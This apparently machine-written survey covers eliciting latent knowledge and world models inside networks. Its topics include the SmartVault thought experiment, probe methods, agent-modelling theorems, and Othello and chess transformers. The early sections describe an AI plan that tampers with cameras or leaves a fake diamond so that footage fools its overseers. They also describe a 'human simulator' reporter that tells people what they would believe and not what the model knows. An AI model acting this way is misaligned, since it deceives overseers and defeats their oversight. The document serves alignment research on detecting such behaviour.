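# Evidence for queryable internal world models in language models and game-playing agents

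## What it would take to query a model's internal predictions

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its overseers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its name and standard form. In that form, a predictor works out what is happening and what will happen next, and a reporter takes the predictor's internal state and a question and returns an answer.

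Most AI systems have no separate component labelled as a predictor. A language model is one network that learns to continue text, and many game-playing agents are networks that learn to pick good moves. Either might contain something that functions as a predictor, or might rely on a large set of shortcuts instead. For oversight, people could in principle read a system's internal estimate of its situation even when its outputs mislead them, but only if the system has one.

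### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators with a diamond inside. Its controls are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates them. A learned predictor forecasts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then compares many action sequences and executes the one whose forecast looks best.

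The problem comes from action sequences that no human can follow. Such a sequence might stop a robber, but it might also leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or feed the camera a picture of a safe one. The footage looks the same in each case, so the search does not favour plans that protect the diamond, and extra cameras help only until it finds a plan that defeats those too. Yet a predictor that correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show must somehow take the tampering into account. That information is the latent knowledge, which a reporter would bring out by answering questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

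An appendix makes the arrangement concrete. The predictor there is a variational autoencoder, a kind of model that sums up a situation in a vector of numbers, z, and generates observations from it. It has three parts:

- p(z | before, action), a distribution over z given the earlier footage and the actions
- p(after | z), a distribution over the later footage given z
- p(z | before, action, after), which infers z once the later footage has come in

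The reporter is a function R(Q, z). During training, a person reviews the footage and the actions, then poses a question Q that seems to have a clear answer. The reporter gets a loss of zero for a good answer and a positive loss for a bad one. Its only information about the situation comes from z. But z has to contain enough information to regenerate the later footage, which makes the wrong kind of reporter possible.

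### Two reporters with the same training score

To show how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". A direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and sets the human's variable to match, so its answer comes from the predictor's representation of the world. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, applies the human's reasoning to them, and returns the conclusion.

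The training questions have to be ones that people can answer confidently. On those questions, what people believe is true, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. The data therefore doesn't favour either reporter under gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and has a lower loss than the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 follow-up, *ELK prize results*, illustrates the difference with two worlds that produce identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. When asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

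*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding an agent for truthful answers does not guarantee honest ones. The paper calls an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it names a value that the agent's own model makes most probable given its observations. The two coincide for a capable enough agent with enough information. But if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally becomes an "evaluation simulator", a more general version of the human simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator.

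The proof covers methods that depend only on behaviour. It leaves open methods that also look inside the agent, which is a good practical reason to study the agent's internals. The proof also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This is generous, because *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 document, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

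### Messier predictors and models within models

The SmartVault has a predictor because it plans by model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding good outcomes, and in the model-based kind, the agent chooses actions using a component that predicts their consequences. Christiano and colleagues chose this design as the clearest case. They add in a footnote that the problem carries over almost word for word to model-free agents, which have no component trained to predict the environment, and to any other system that has learned something useful for its training task. That seems right for the statement of the problem, but it leaves open where in a model-free agent to attach the reporter.

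*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses Bayes nets as a simple case, but does not expect AI systems or people to use them. A real predictor might not divide into a part that works out what is going on and a part that renders the footage. It might rely on heuristics and correlations, use different kinds of model in different situations, reason deductively, or learn new things while it runs. The report still considers the simple case useful because a method meant for the worst case has to work there too, and a messier system is unlikely to make honest reporting easier, though it may delay the point at which a method fails. As a caricature, a method that works on Bayes nets of up to 10⁹ parameters might keep working in a messy system of up to 10¹², because most of the messy system's parameters do not belong to any single model. The report also acknowledges that it cannot specify in general what the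 translating functions should do, or why such functions should exist at all.

The prize results add a harder possible case, in which a predictor stores its view of the world as a list of claims in some internal language. The location of a given fact could then depend on the order in which the predictor came across other facts, and a tiny change in the stored numbers, equivalent to inserting "not", could reverse the meaning. A reporter that looks in a fixed place would fail. Experiments can rule out this kind of storage for a particular fact by showing that a simple readout from one fixed location works across many inputs.

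The appendix on learned optimizers considers a further problem. While processing a single input, a predictor might train a small special-purpose model of the objects involved so that it can simulate them faster. The inner model would then have latent knowledge of its own, and an outer reporter would in effect have to solve ELK again for every input. Or the predictor might use an inner model to choose which calculations to carry out on an internal scratchpad. Those calculations might also build up knowledge, so a reporter would have to look in both places. Christiano and colleagues think a realistic AI will probably contain many inner models in a "complicated and fuzzy mess". They sketch some remedies, such as identifying the inner learner so that people can apply ELK to it directly, but they set the matter aside until someone has solved the simpler case. Finding a readable world model inside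 a network therefore doesn't rule out other models, one of which may be producing the output that worries the overseers.

### Inside a transformer

Given some text, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token, an objective that doesn't refer to the world the text describes.

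Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the standard description. Each token starts out as a vector h₀. Layer ℓ then adds two things to the vector it receives:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms the vector at one position by itself, and h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention term is added. The running total is called the residual stream. Each attention head and MLP neuron reads from the stream and writes to it through its own fixed linear maps, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes, and all the writes add up. A network's activations are the numbers it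 computes on a given input, and in a transformer these are mostly the contents of the residual stream. A single number in the stream seldom has a single meaning. Networks can store more features than the stream has dimensions by using overlapping directions that can interfere with one another, which is called superposition.

Researchers have two basic tools for working with activations. A probe is a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a chosen variable from them, and an intervention changes them to test whether the network's output changes as expected. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe an early use of both ideas. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose value tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative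 reviews when they held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

### Forecasters, text predictors and agents that only act

Some existing systems have an explicit predictor. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that takes the history of an agent's session and the agent's next action, and predicts the resulting observation, such as a software tool's response. In *LaLa-World* (2026), a pretrained language model predicts future states as vectors, and a planner uses the predictions to control simulated and real robots. In such systems it is clear where a reporter should attach, but it may be unclear what it would find. Li and colleagues point out that a network that forecasts observations does not necessarily contain a world model in their sense, which is an internal state from which a simple function can recover facts about the environment.

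An ordinary language model also makes predictions, but about text. Tracking who is in which room helps it continue a detective story, but so does remembering how detective stories usually go. The same layers that might infer the situation also select the next word. There is a further complication for ELK. Because people wrote the text, a network that predicts it well needs a good model of what people believe, so it already contains the ingredients of a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues observe that as language models improve, it will become less clear whether their words express their own beliefs or predict what a human would say.

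A model-free agent is the hardest case because its training never compares a forecast of the environment with what happened. It outputs a preference over actions, often with an estimate of how well it is doing, and it learns about the environment only as far as that improves its choices. Some game systems fall in between, such as AlphaZero, which searches ahead using the rules of the game, and MuZero, which searches using dynamics it has learned.

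### Five properties, on a three-by-three board

Evidence about such systems can bear on five separate properties, and a network may have some without the others. Noughts and crosses can illustrate all five. In this example, the squares are numbered 1 to 9, with rows 1-2-3, 4-5-6 and 7-8-9, and X moves first. A transformer receives the moves as a list of squares, never a picture of the board, and learns to predict the next move in games between decent players. After the list 5, 1, 2, X holds the centre and the top middle, O holds a corner, and X threatens to complete the middle column at 8.

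Suppose that a probe reads the owner of every square from the activations without error. This shows nothing. Moves in odd positions on the list belong to X, so a linear readout of the raw list gives the owners just as well. The floor, meaning how well simple features of the input already predict the variable, is at 100 per cent, and there is no headroom above it. X's threat at 8 is another matter. The lists 2, 3, 5 and 7, 3, 9 both produce it, while 2, 3, 9 and 7, 3, 5 do not. But the two pairs contain exactly the same moves at the same turns. Any linear score on the raw list therefore has the same total over the first pair as over the second, and no cut-off can tell them apart. If a linear probe on the activations does tell them apart, some of the work has happened inside the network. The property to look for is that *the variable is decodable beyond what the input gives away*. (Othello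 offers more headroom, because discs change colour as the game goes on, and a transformer trained on Othello move lists, known as Othello-GPT, has become the standard test case.)

A probe can score well even when the network contributes little. Li and colleagues note that counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear map of geography, so the network may have added little to a map found inside a language model. The probe can also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in a vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only memorise. A linear probe that scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech still scored 71.2 per cent on the random labels. As *Excess Separability* (2026) explains, a powerful enough probe recovers anything that can be computed from the input, and a failed linear probe shows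 only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, therefore interprets a probe's score by comparing it with baselines and controls. For the board, one good control is a probe on a network with random weights, since even random weights can transform the move list in a way that makes some threats linearly readable.

A successful probe does not show that *the network uses the variable*. Li and colleagues imagine activations that fall into two halves, with a world model in one half and later layers that read only the other. A probe would find the world model even though the later layers never used it. An intervention can expose this. After 5, 1, 2, the network should predict that O will block at 8. If we overwrite the part of the activations that encodes the threat so that it encodes a threat at 9, the predicted reply should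 move to 9. If it stays at 8, the probe may have found information the network doesn't use. It may also have found only one of several copies, because later layers of a transformer can write the same information back into the residual stream. Li and colleagues warn that an effective edit may therefore have to cover several layers. These first two properties are close to the informal criteria Christiano and colleagues use to judge whether a model knows something. They look for a feature of the computation that is robustly correlated with the fact, and they require that the correlation be responsible for the model's lower loss.

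The lists 5, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 5 lead to the same board, so a coherent world model treats them as the same state. Slightly different move probabilities would matter little, since the order may hint at who is playing, but a different predicted threat would matter. A coherent model also keeps different states apart. The list 5, 2, 1 fills the same three squares as 5, 1, 2, but X now threatens 9. A network that merged these two states would still name only legal moves, so a test of legality would not catch the error. Perfect behaviour does not prove that a network contains a world model either. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences. For general-purpose systems, they suspect that the most anyone will find is a local world model, which applies to some situations and has no bearing on others.

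The fourth property is that *the state estimate is separable*, meaning that one can identify it and read it apart from the computation that chooses the output. After 5, 1, 2, the square that X threatens is also the square where O should play, so a probe for the threat might really be reading the network's chosen move. The list 5, 1, 9, 4, 2 distinguishes the two. X still threatens 8, but X has failed to block the left-hand column and O can win at once on 7, so a readout of the threat should give 8 while the network plays 7. The threat could sit in the residual stream, mixed in with everything else, for later layers to read when they choose a move. That would be enough for a reporter that can pick it out, so the network need not have a board module with its own wiring, like the predictor in the SmartVault. A reporter would fail if the network went straight from patterns of moves to replies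 without ever representing the threat itself.

The last property, which depends on the reporter as much as on the network, is that *its answers stay right beyond the cases its training labels cover*. Suppose the labels come from a beginner who checks rows and columns for threats but overlooks diagonals, and the training set includes only positions where the beginner is right. A direct translator, which reads the network's estimate of the threat, and a human simulator, which applies the beginner's rule to the move list, will agree on every training example. After the moves 5, 2, 1, X holds the centre and a corner. The direct translator returns 9, and the human simulator returns no threat. Anyone who knows the game can see that 9 is right. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) similarly train probes on easier questions and test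 them on harder ones whose answers they know. This kind of test isn't available in the cases that motivated ELK, because nobody knows the answers.

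## Theoretical arguments that capable agents must contain a world model

### Good regulators and robust decisions

Several theorems are meant to show that anything that controls its environment well enough must have a model of that environment. If they apply to AI systems, we can expect a capable system to contain something like a predictor, even without looking inside it.

The oldest argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. A regulator is a device that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does for a room. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system, meaning that the two share a structure. According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, people still debate whether the proof supports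 the 1970 paper's title.

The standard objection, made by Richens and Everitt (2024) in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, is that the theorem proves only that some optimal regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. Conant and Ashby's "model" is this mapping from states to responses, and it can be trivial. For example, if opening a boiler's valve is the best response at every pressure, then a valve that is stuck open is a perfect regulator and counts as a model of the boiler by this standard.

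Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about agents that cope with changes in their environment. An agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision, and its score depends on both the decision and the environment. A causal Bayes net, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, describes the environment. Someone alters the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must decide well without retraining.

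If an agent makes the best decision under every such change to every variable, and under random mixtures of changes, then for almost all tasks its decisions are enough to reconstruct the whole causal network upstream of the score. This includes relations between variables the agent never observes. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstruction has errors in proportion to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links.

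The proof relies on points where the agent's best decision changes. For example, a doctor who sorts patients by risk might move to a ward where some patients have had a treatment that cures diseases but causes side effects. As the share of treated patients rises, the doctor's best decision may change. At the point where it does, the old and new decisions have the same expected score, which gives an equation linking the probabilities in the net. Other mixtures of changes give more equations, until there are enough to solve for the whole net.

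This is a demanding condition, since few real agents cope with changes to every variable. The original proof also applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, as in classifying images but not in playing a game. A later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the result to decisions that affect the environment.

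### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state in full and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. Richens and colleagues call any sufficiently accurate estimate of these transition probabilities a world model, wherever it comes from.

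The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may require several of these in order, and it may allow a choice between sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent chooses each action deterministically from the goal and the history so far. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

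For an action that leads to a given outcome with probability p, the agent's choices determine an estimate p̂ such that:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, a robot might face a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes and closes again afterwards. We give the robot a choice of two tasks. It can sound a horn and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can flash a light and then push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how many pushes work, so its best strategy is to choose the task it is more likely to succeed at, and its first action reveals which one it chose.

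| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Light |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Light |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Horn |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Horn |

As we raise k from zero, the robot switches from the light to the horn at k = 7. The procedure subtracts a half from 7 and divides by the number of tries, 10, giving an estimate of 0.65. Any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, so ten tries cannot give a more precise estimate. With 100 tries, the switch comes at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the full set of transition probabilities.

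A less competent robot gives a less precise answer. With a failure rate of 0.5, it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. Ten tries correspond to a goal of depth 21, for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.14 for a perfect robot and 0.20 for this one. For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer. Therefore, even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it does reasonably well at very long tasks compared with the best possible agent.

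The argument is weaker for rare events. If the door opened on one push in a hundred, the robot would always prefer "at most k" in ten tries, just as it would if the door never opened. A competent agent need not know about transitions that are unlikely enough, some of which may matter to an overseer.

A simpler procedure asks the robot to choose between runs of successes and runs of failures. Our robot prefers the task of opening the door three times in a row (probability 0.343) to that of failing once (0.3), but prefers failing once to opening it four times in a row (0.240). These two choices show that p is between 0.68 and 0.72. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that goals of this kind, with only two alternatives each, are enough to recover the probabilities with an error that shrinks as log n / n.

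Richens and colleagues tested a version of the simpler procedure in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. As goal depth increased from 10 to 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 to 0.155 for the agents with the least experience, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for those with the most. The procedure recovered these approximate probabilities even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But the agents were model-based, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from behaviour and doesn't test whether model-free agents form one.

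### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If the robot only ever has to achieve a goal with its next action, then to choose perfectly it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If pushing opens the door more often than pulling, the robot pushes, whether the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.07 and 0.02. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can derive any bound on the transition probabilities from such choices. Longer goals reveal more because the robot chooses between two alternatives that concern the same action, so its choice shows whether that action's probability is above or below a fixed threshold.

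A game-playing agent usually has only one goal, which is to win. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that, with n states and m actions, an optimal policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about the environment, the length of a list giving one action for each state. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. A full world model would have to specify 100 probability distributions, one for each action in each state. Winning at one game therefore guarantees some knowledge of its rules and dynamics, but much less than the theorem about many goals guarantees.

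The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything, which rules out the situations that motivate ELK. Cifuentes drops this assumption and allows the agent to choose at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half. The result then holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This sounds impossible, but the goals still refer to the true states. A blindfolded robot can wander about at random until it has pushed the door ten times, without ever learning whether the door opened. Its one real decision is still between the horn and the light, and to make it well the robot must know how often the door opens. (Random wandering is good enough because the goals have no deadline, and Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if speed mattered.)

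The theorem's guarantee does not hold if the goals refer to observations, because an agent can then be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the SmartVault, people judge the camera footage. If an agent learned only to produce good footage, its goals would refer to observations, and the theorem would not guarantee that it knew where the diamond was.

Another gap is that extracting information from an agent's behaviour shows that the information exists, but leaves open whether it is stored in a particular part of the agent. This matters most to anyone hoping to attach a reporter. For example, the robot's program could be a table with one entry for each k from 0 to 10: "light" for 0 to 6 and "horn" for 7 to 10. An outsider can work out from this table that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time, but no part of the program stores that number or uses it to choose.

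Richens and colleagues point out that a network's choices are a function of its activations, so the activations must encode the world model too. This is true of the activations taken over many goals. But on any single run, the network has one goal and makes one choice, and the theorem allows the activations to contain only the answer to that one comparison. A reporter reading them might recover only one fact about the door, that seven or fewer openings are more likely than eight or more.

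An agent that had to handle every possible goal would be hard to build from lookup tables, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A network of realistic size would have to compute its answers, and an internal estimate of the probabilities would be an obvious basis for them. This seems to be the best reason to expect a readable model inside a general agent, but it is a plausibility argument that goes beyond the theorem. The 2025 proof needs only about n goals for each transition. Requiring fewer goals extends the theorem to weaker agents, but it also makes the theorem's conditions easier to satisfy with a table.

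Overseers could try using the extraction procedure itself as a reporter, since it needs no labels or access to the network's internals and works for every agent that meets the assumptions. However, it recovers the true probabilities only if the agent performs well on the goals in the questions, and people can't check whether it does in the cases that matter for ELK. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that performs well according to its own model. For such an agent, the procedure returns that model, including its mistakes. This is closer to the goal of ELK, but it assumes that the agent has a model and that its choices accurately reflect it.

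### Belief states in sequence predictors

Whether a language model tracks the situation behind the text is an open question. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) investigated it in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using small transformers and artificial data from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. The transformer sees only the tokens.

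One of their examples repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. The hidden state is the position in the cycle. An observer who knows the cycle but not the position starts by giving each position a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit. The observer therefore gives a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the next token is also a 1, it must be the random bit, so the observer now knows the position for certain.

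A belief state is a probability distribution of this kind over the hidden states. On seeing token x, an ideal observer updates the belief η by Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ1)

The matrix Tₓ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The 1 in the denominator is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

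The same cycle shows why a predictor might keep more information than the next token requires. After 0, 1, the next token is the random bit. After 1, 0, it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both histories therefore give the same prediction for the next token. But if that token is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that has merged the two histories and kept no other record of them will make a mistake one step later.

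In the main experiment, the data came from a process with three hidden states, whose belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the correct belief state for each input. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional plane of the activations. A regression fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the rest, but when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, its predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, which shows that it isn't just a by-product of the architecture or the input.

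A second process emits two random bits, then a third token that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. The distances between belief states in the network matched the correct distances closely (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The regression succeeded only on the combined activations of all the layers, so a reporter attached to one layer would have missed part of the belief state.

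These systems are small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, or even a board game, the full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could store it only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use the belief states they found. Good prediction also does not require a linear code, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the second task without one. Finally, the theory requires an optimal predictor to distinguish between situations only if they differ in the future tokens they would produce.

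### Why training produces features the next token does not need

The argument from future tokens is less conclusive for transformers than for networks that carry a single running state. A transformer can look back at every earlier position, so it could in principle work out the situation later. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain how training can still lead a transformer to compute this information early. They call a feature useless at a position if an optimal next-token predictor could do without it there.

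The training signal for a feature at a given position and layer splits into three parts, which add up exactly to the whole. Direct learning comes from the error on the next token. Pre-caching comes from errors on later tokens, because later positions can use attention to read what the network computed earlier. Circuit sharing comes from paths that bypass the feature's location. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if a computation is useful somewhere, the network tends to carry it out everywhere.

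To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained some networks with pre-caching blocked, some with different weights for early and late positions, and some with both changes. In one toy task, the network sees random tokens and must then produce those that most often followed the letter A. While it reads the random tokens, knowing that the previous one was an A doesn't help it predict the next. Ordinary networks still represented whether the previous token was an A. Networks with both changes represented this worst, and no network with pre-caching blocked could learn the task.

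In small models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but barely affected how well probes could read parts of speech. Simple grammar helps predict the next word, so the models can learn it without pre-caching. Pre-caching did contribute to a feature that tracked how far the story had progressed.

Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2, a pretrained language model from Google. They removed features one at a time and measured the ratio between the effect on the next token and the effect on later ones. The features with the highest and lowest ratios were disproportionately about code and other formal text. They then trained a linear readout to predict tokens several steps ahead, and found that it relied less on features with large effects on later tokens. Being able to read future tokens from activations is therefore weak evidence that the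 network is preparing for them, since features that help with the next token may also help with later ones.

One study trained a transformer on random Othello games and sorted the squares at each turn by whether they affected which moves were legal next. Linear probes decoded the state of the relevant squares more accurately than that of the irrelevant ones in every layer, and the gap widened with depth. The study then repeated the training run with the same data in the same order to measure how much each part of the training signal contributed to the network's representation of each square. For relevant squares, the 95 per cent interval for direct learning was 2.9 to 12.4. For irrelevant squares, that interval included zero (−4.7 to 2.7), but pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1) and circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9) still contributed.

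So the network learns the whole board, but it learns the parts that matter for the next move better than the rest. This helps explain why coherence tests have found that such networks confuse boards with the same legal moves. It also matters for ELK, because a fact that doesn't affect a system's next output is hard to infer from its behaviour, so people would need a reporter to find it.

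## Reading the board from Othello and chess transformers

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start on the centre squares, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then turn over. A player who has no such move passes. The list of moves shows who placed a disc on each square, but a disc can turn over many times, so one has to work through the flips to find out whose it is now.

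In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of this kind. It has 8 layers, 512 numbers in its residual stream and about 25 million parameters. Each of its 60 tokens stands for a square where a player can place a disc. The tokens start out as random vectors, so nothing in the input shows that B4 and C4 are neighbours, or that there is a board at all. The model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its only task was to predict the next move.

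In games it had not seen, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. A second network, trained on about 140,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5 per cent of the time.

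They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20 per cent in every layer, compared with 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer did far better, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent after the seventh layer. On the championship network, their lowest error rate was 9.4 per cent.

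A nonlinear probe can do some computation of its own, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. An untrained network with random weights still passes on a good deal of information about the moves, but the same kind of nonlinear probe could not get its error rate below 25 per cent on that network. The trained network must therefore do most of the computation. The concern was partly justified, however, because the probe did the last step itself.

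### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) examined the same network with different labels. Their linear probes classified each square as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move), "yours" (the opponent's) or empty. Accuracy rose from 90.9 per cent after the first layer to 99.6 per cent after the seventh. Linear probes for black, white and empty never got above 75 per cent.

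The start of a game shows how the two codings differ. D4 and E5 hold black discs, and D5 and E4 hold white ones. Black plays F4, which traps the white disc on E4 between F4 and D4 and turns it black. White replies with F3, which traps the disc on E4 diagonally between F3 and D5 and turns it white again.

| Moves so far | Player to move | E4 | E4 as coded | D4 | D4 as coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
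| None | Black | White | Yours | Black | Mine |
| F4 | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |
| F4, F3 | Black | White | Yours | Black | Mine |

The code for the disc on E4 stays the same through two colour changes, while the code for the disc on D4 changes every turn even though that disc is never flipped.

This coding suits the network's task. If F3 is empty, E4 is yours and D5 is mine, then F3 is a legal move, whichever color is moving. If the network coded the squares as black and white, it would need a separate rule for each player.

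The mine/yours encoding also explains why the first linear probes failed. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. A linear probe can only compute a score of the form am + bt + c. The scores for the two black cases (m and t both +1, or both −1) add up to 2c, as do the scores for the two white cases, so no cut-off can separate black from white, as with the threats in noughts and crosses. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, so it could recover the colours.

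On average over a game, just under half the squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would score about 73 per cent, so the linear probe's 75 per cent is only slightly better.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello network and found the same contrast. Probe accuracy was about 75 per cent in every layer when squares were labelled black and white, and up to 99.5 per cent when they were labelled mine and yours. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that the mine-and-yours coding also works for networks trained on Othello variants with altered rules. Both 2023 papers also found attention heads that read only from every second move, as one would expect in a network that tracks the two players' moves separately.

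Nanda and colleagues found other information with linear probes. One probe identified the discs that the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of up to 97 per cent (F1 combines the share of flips that the probe detects with the share of its detections that are correct). Another distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy as soon as the first attention heads had run. This distinction is easy because a square stays occupied once someone has played there.

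They also compared the layers at which the whole board and the correct set of legal moves first became readable. From about the middle of the game onwards, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. The network may have shortcuts for crowded boards, where most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. So even when the board is readable, the network does not always base its next prediction on it.

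### A chess network that also estimates skill

Random games are artificial, and the linear method had worked poorly on the network trained on championship games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this network had seen too few games. Karvonen tested this idea with chess because billions of human games are available online. Two networks were trained on 16 million of these games, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Each network reads a game in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character.

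The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. All 100 games in a sample had diverged from every training game by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying games from memory.

A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which gives 13 possible states. Karvonen trained one set of linear probes on positions with White to move and another on positions with Black to move. This avoids the difficulty with colours, because "mine" always means the same colour when the player to move is fixed. On 10,000 new games, the best probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1 per cent in the smaller one. Probes on untrained networks classified about 75 per cent correctly.

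The gap between 75 and 99.6 probably overstates what the trained network adds. Chess notation names the piece and the square it moves to, so the starting position and a simple record of the last piece to arrive on each square would give much of the board. The board became readable by layer 6 in the smaller network but only around layer 12 in the larger one, so a reporter built for one network might not work at the same layer in another.

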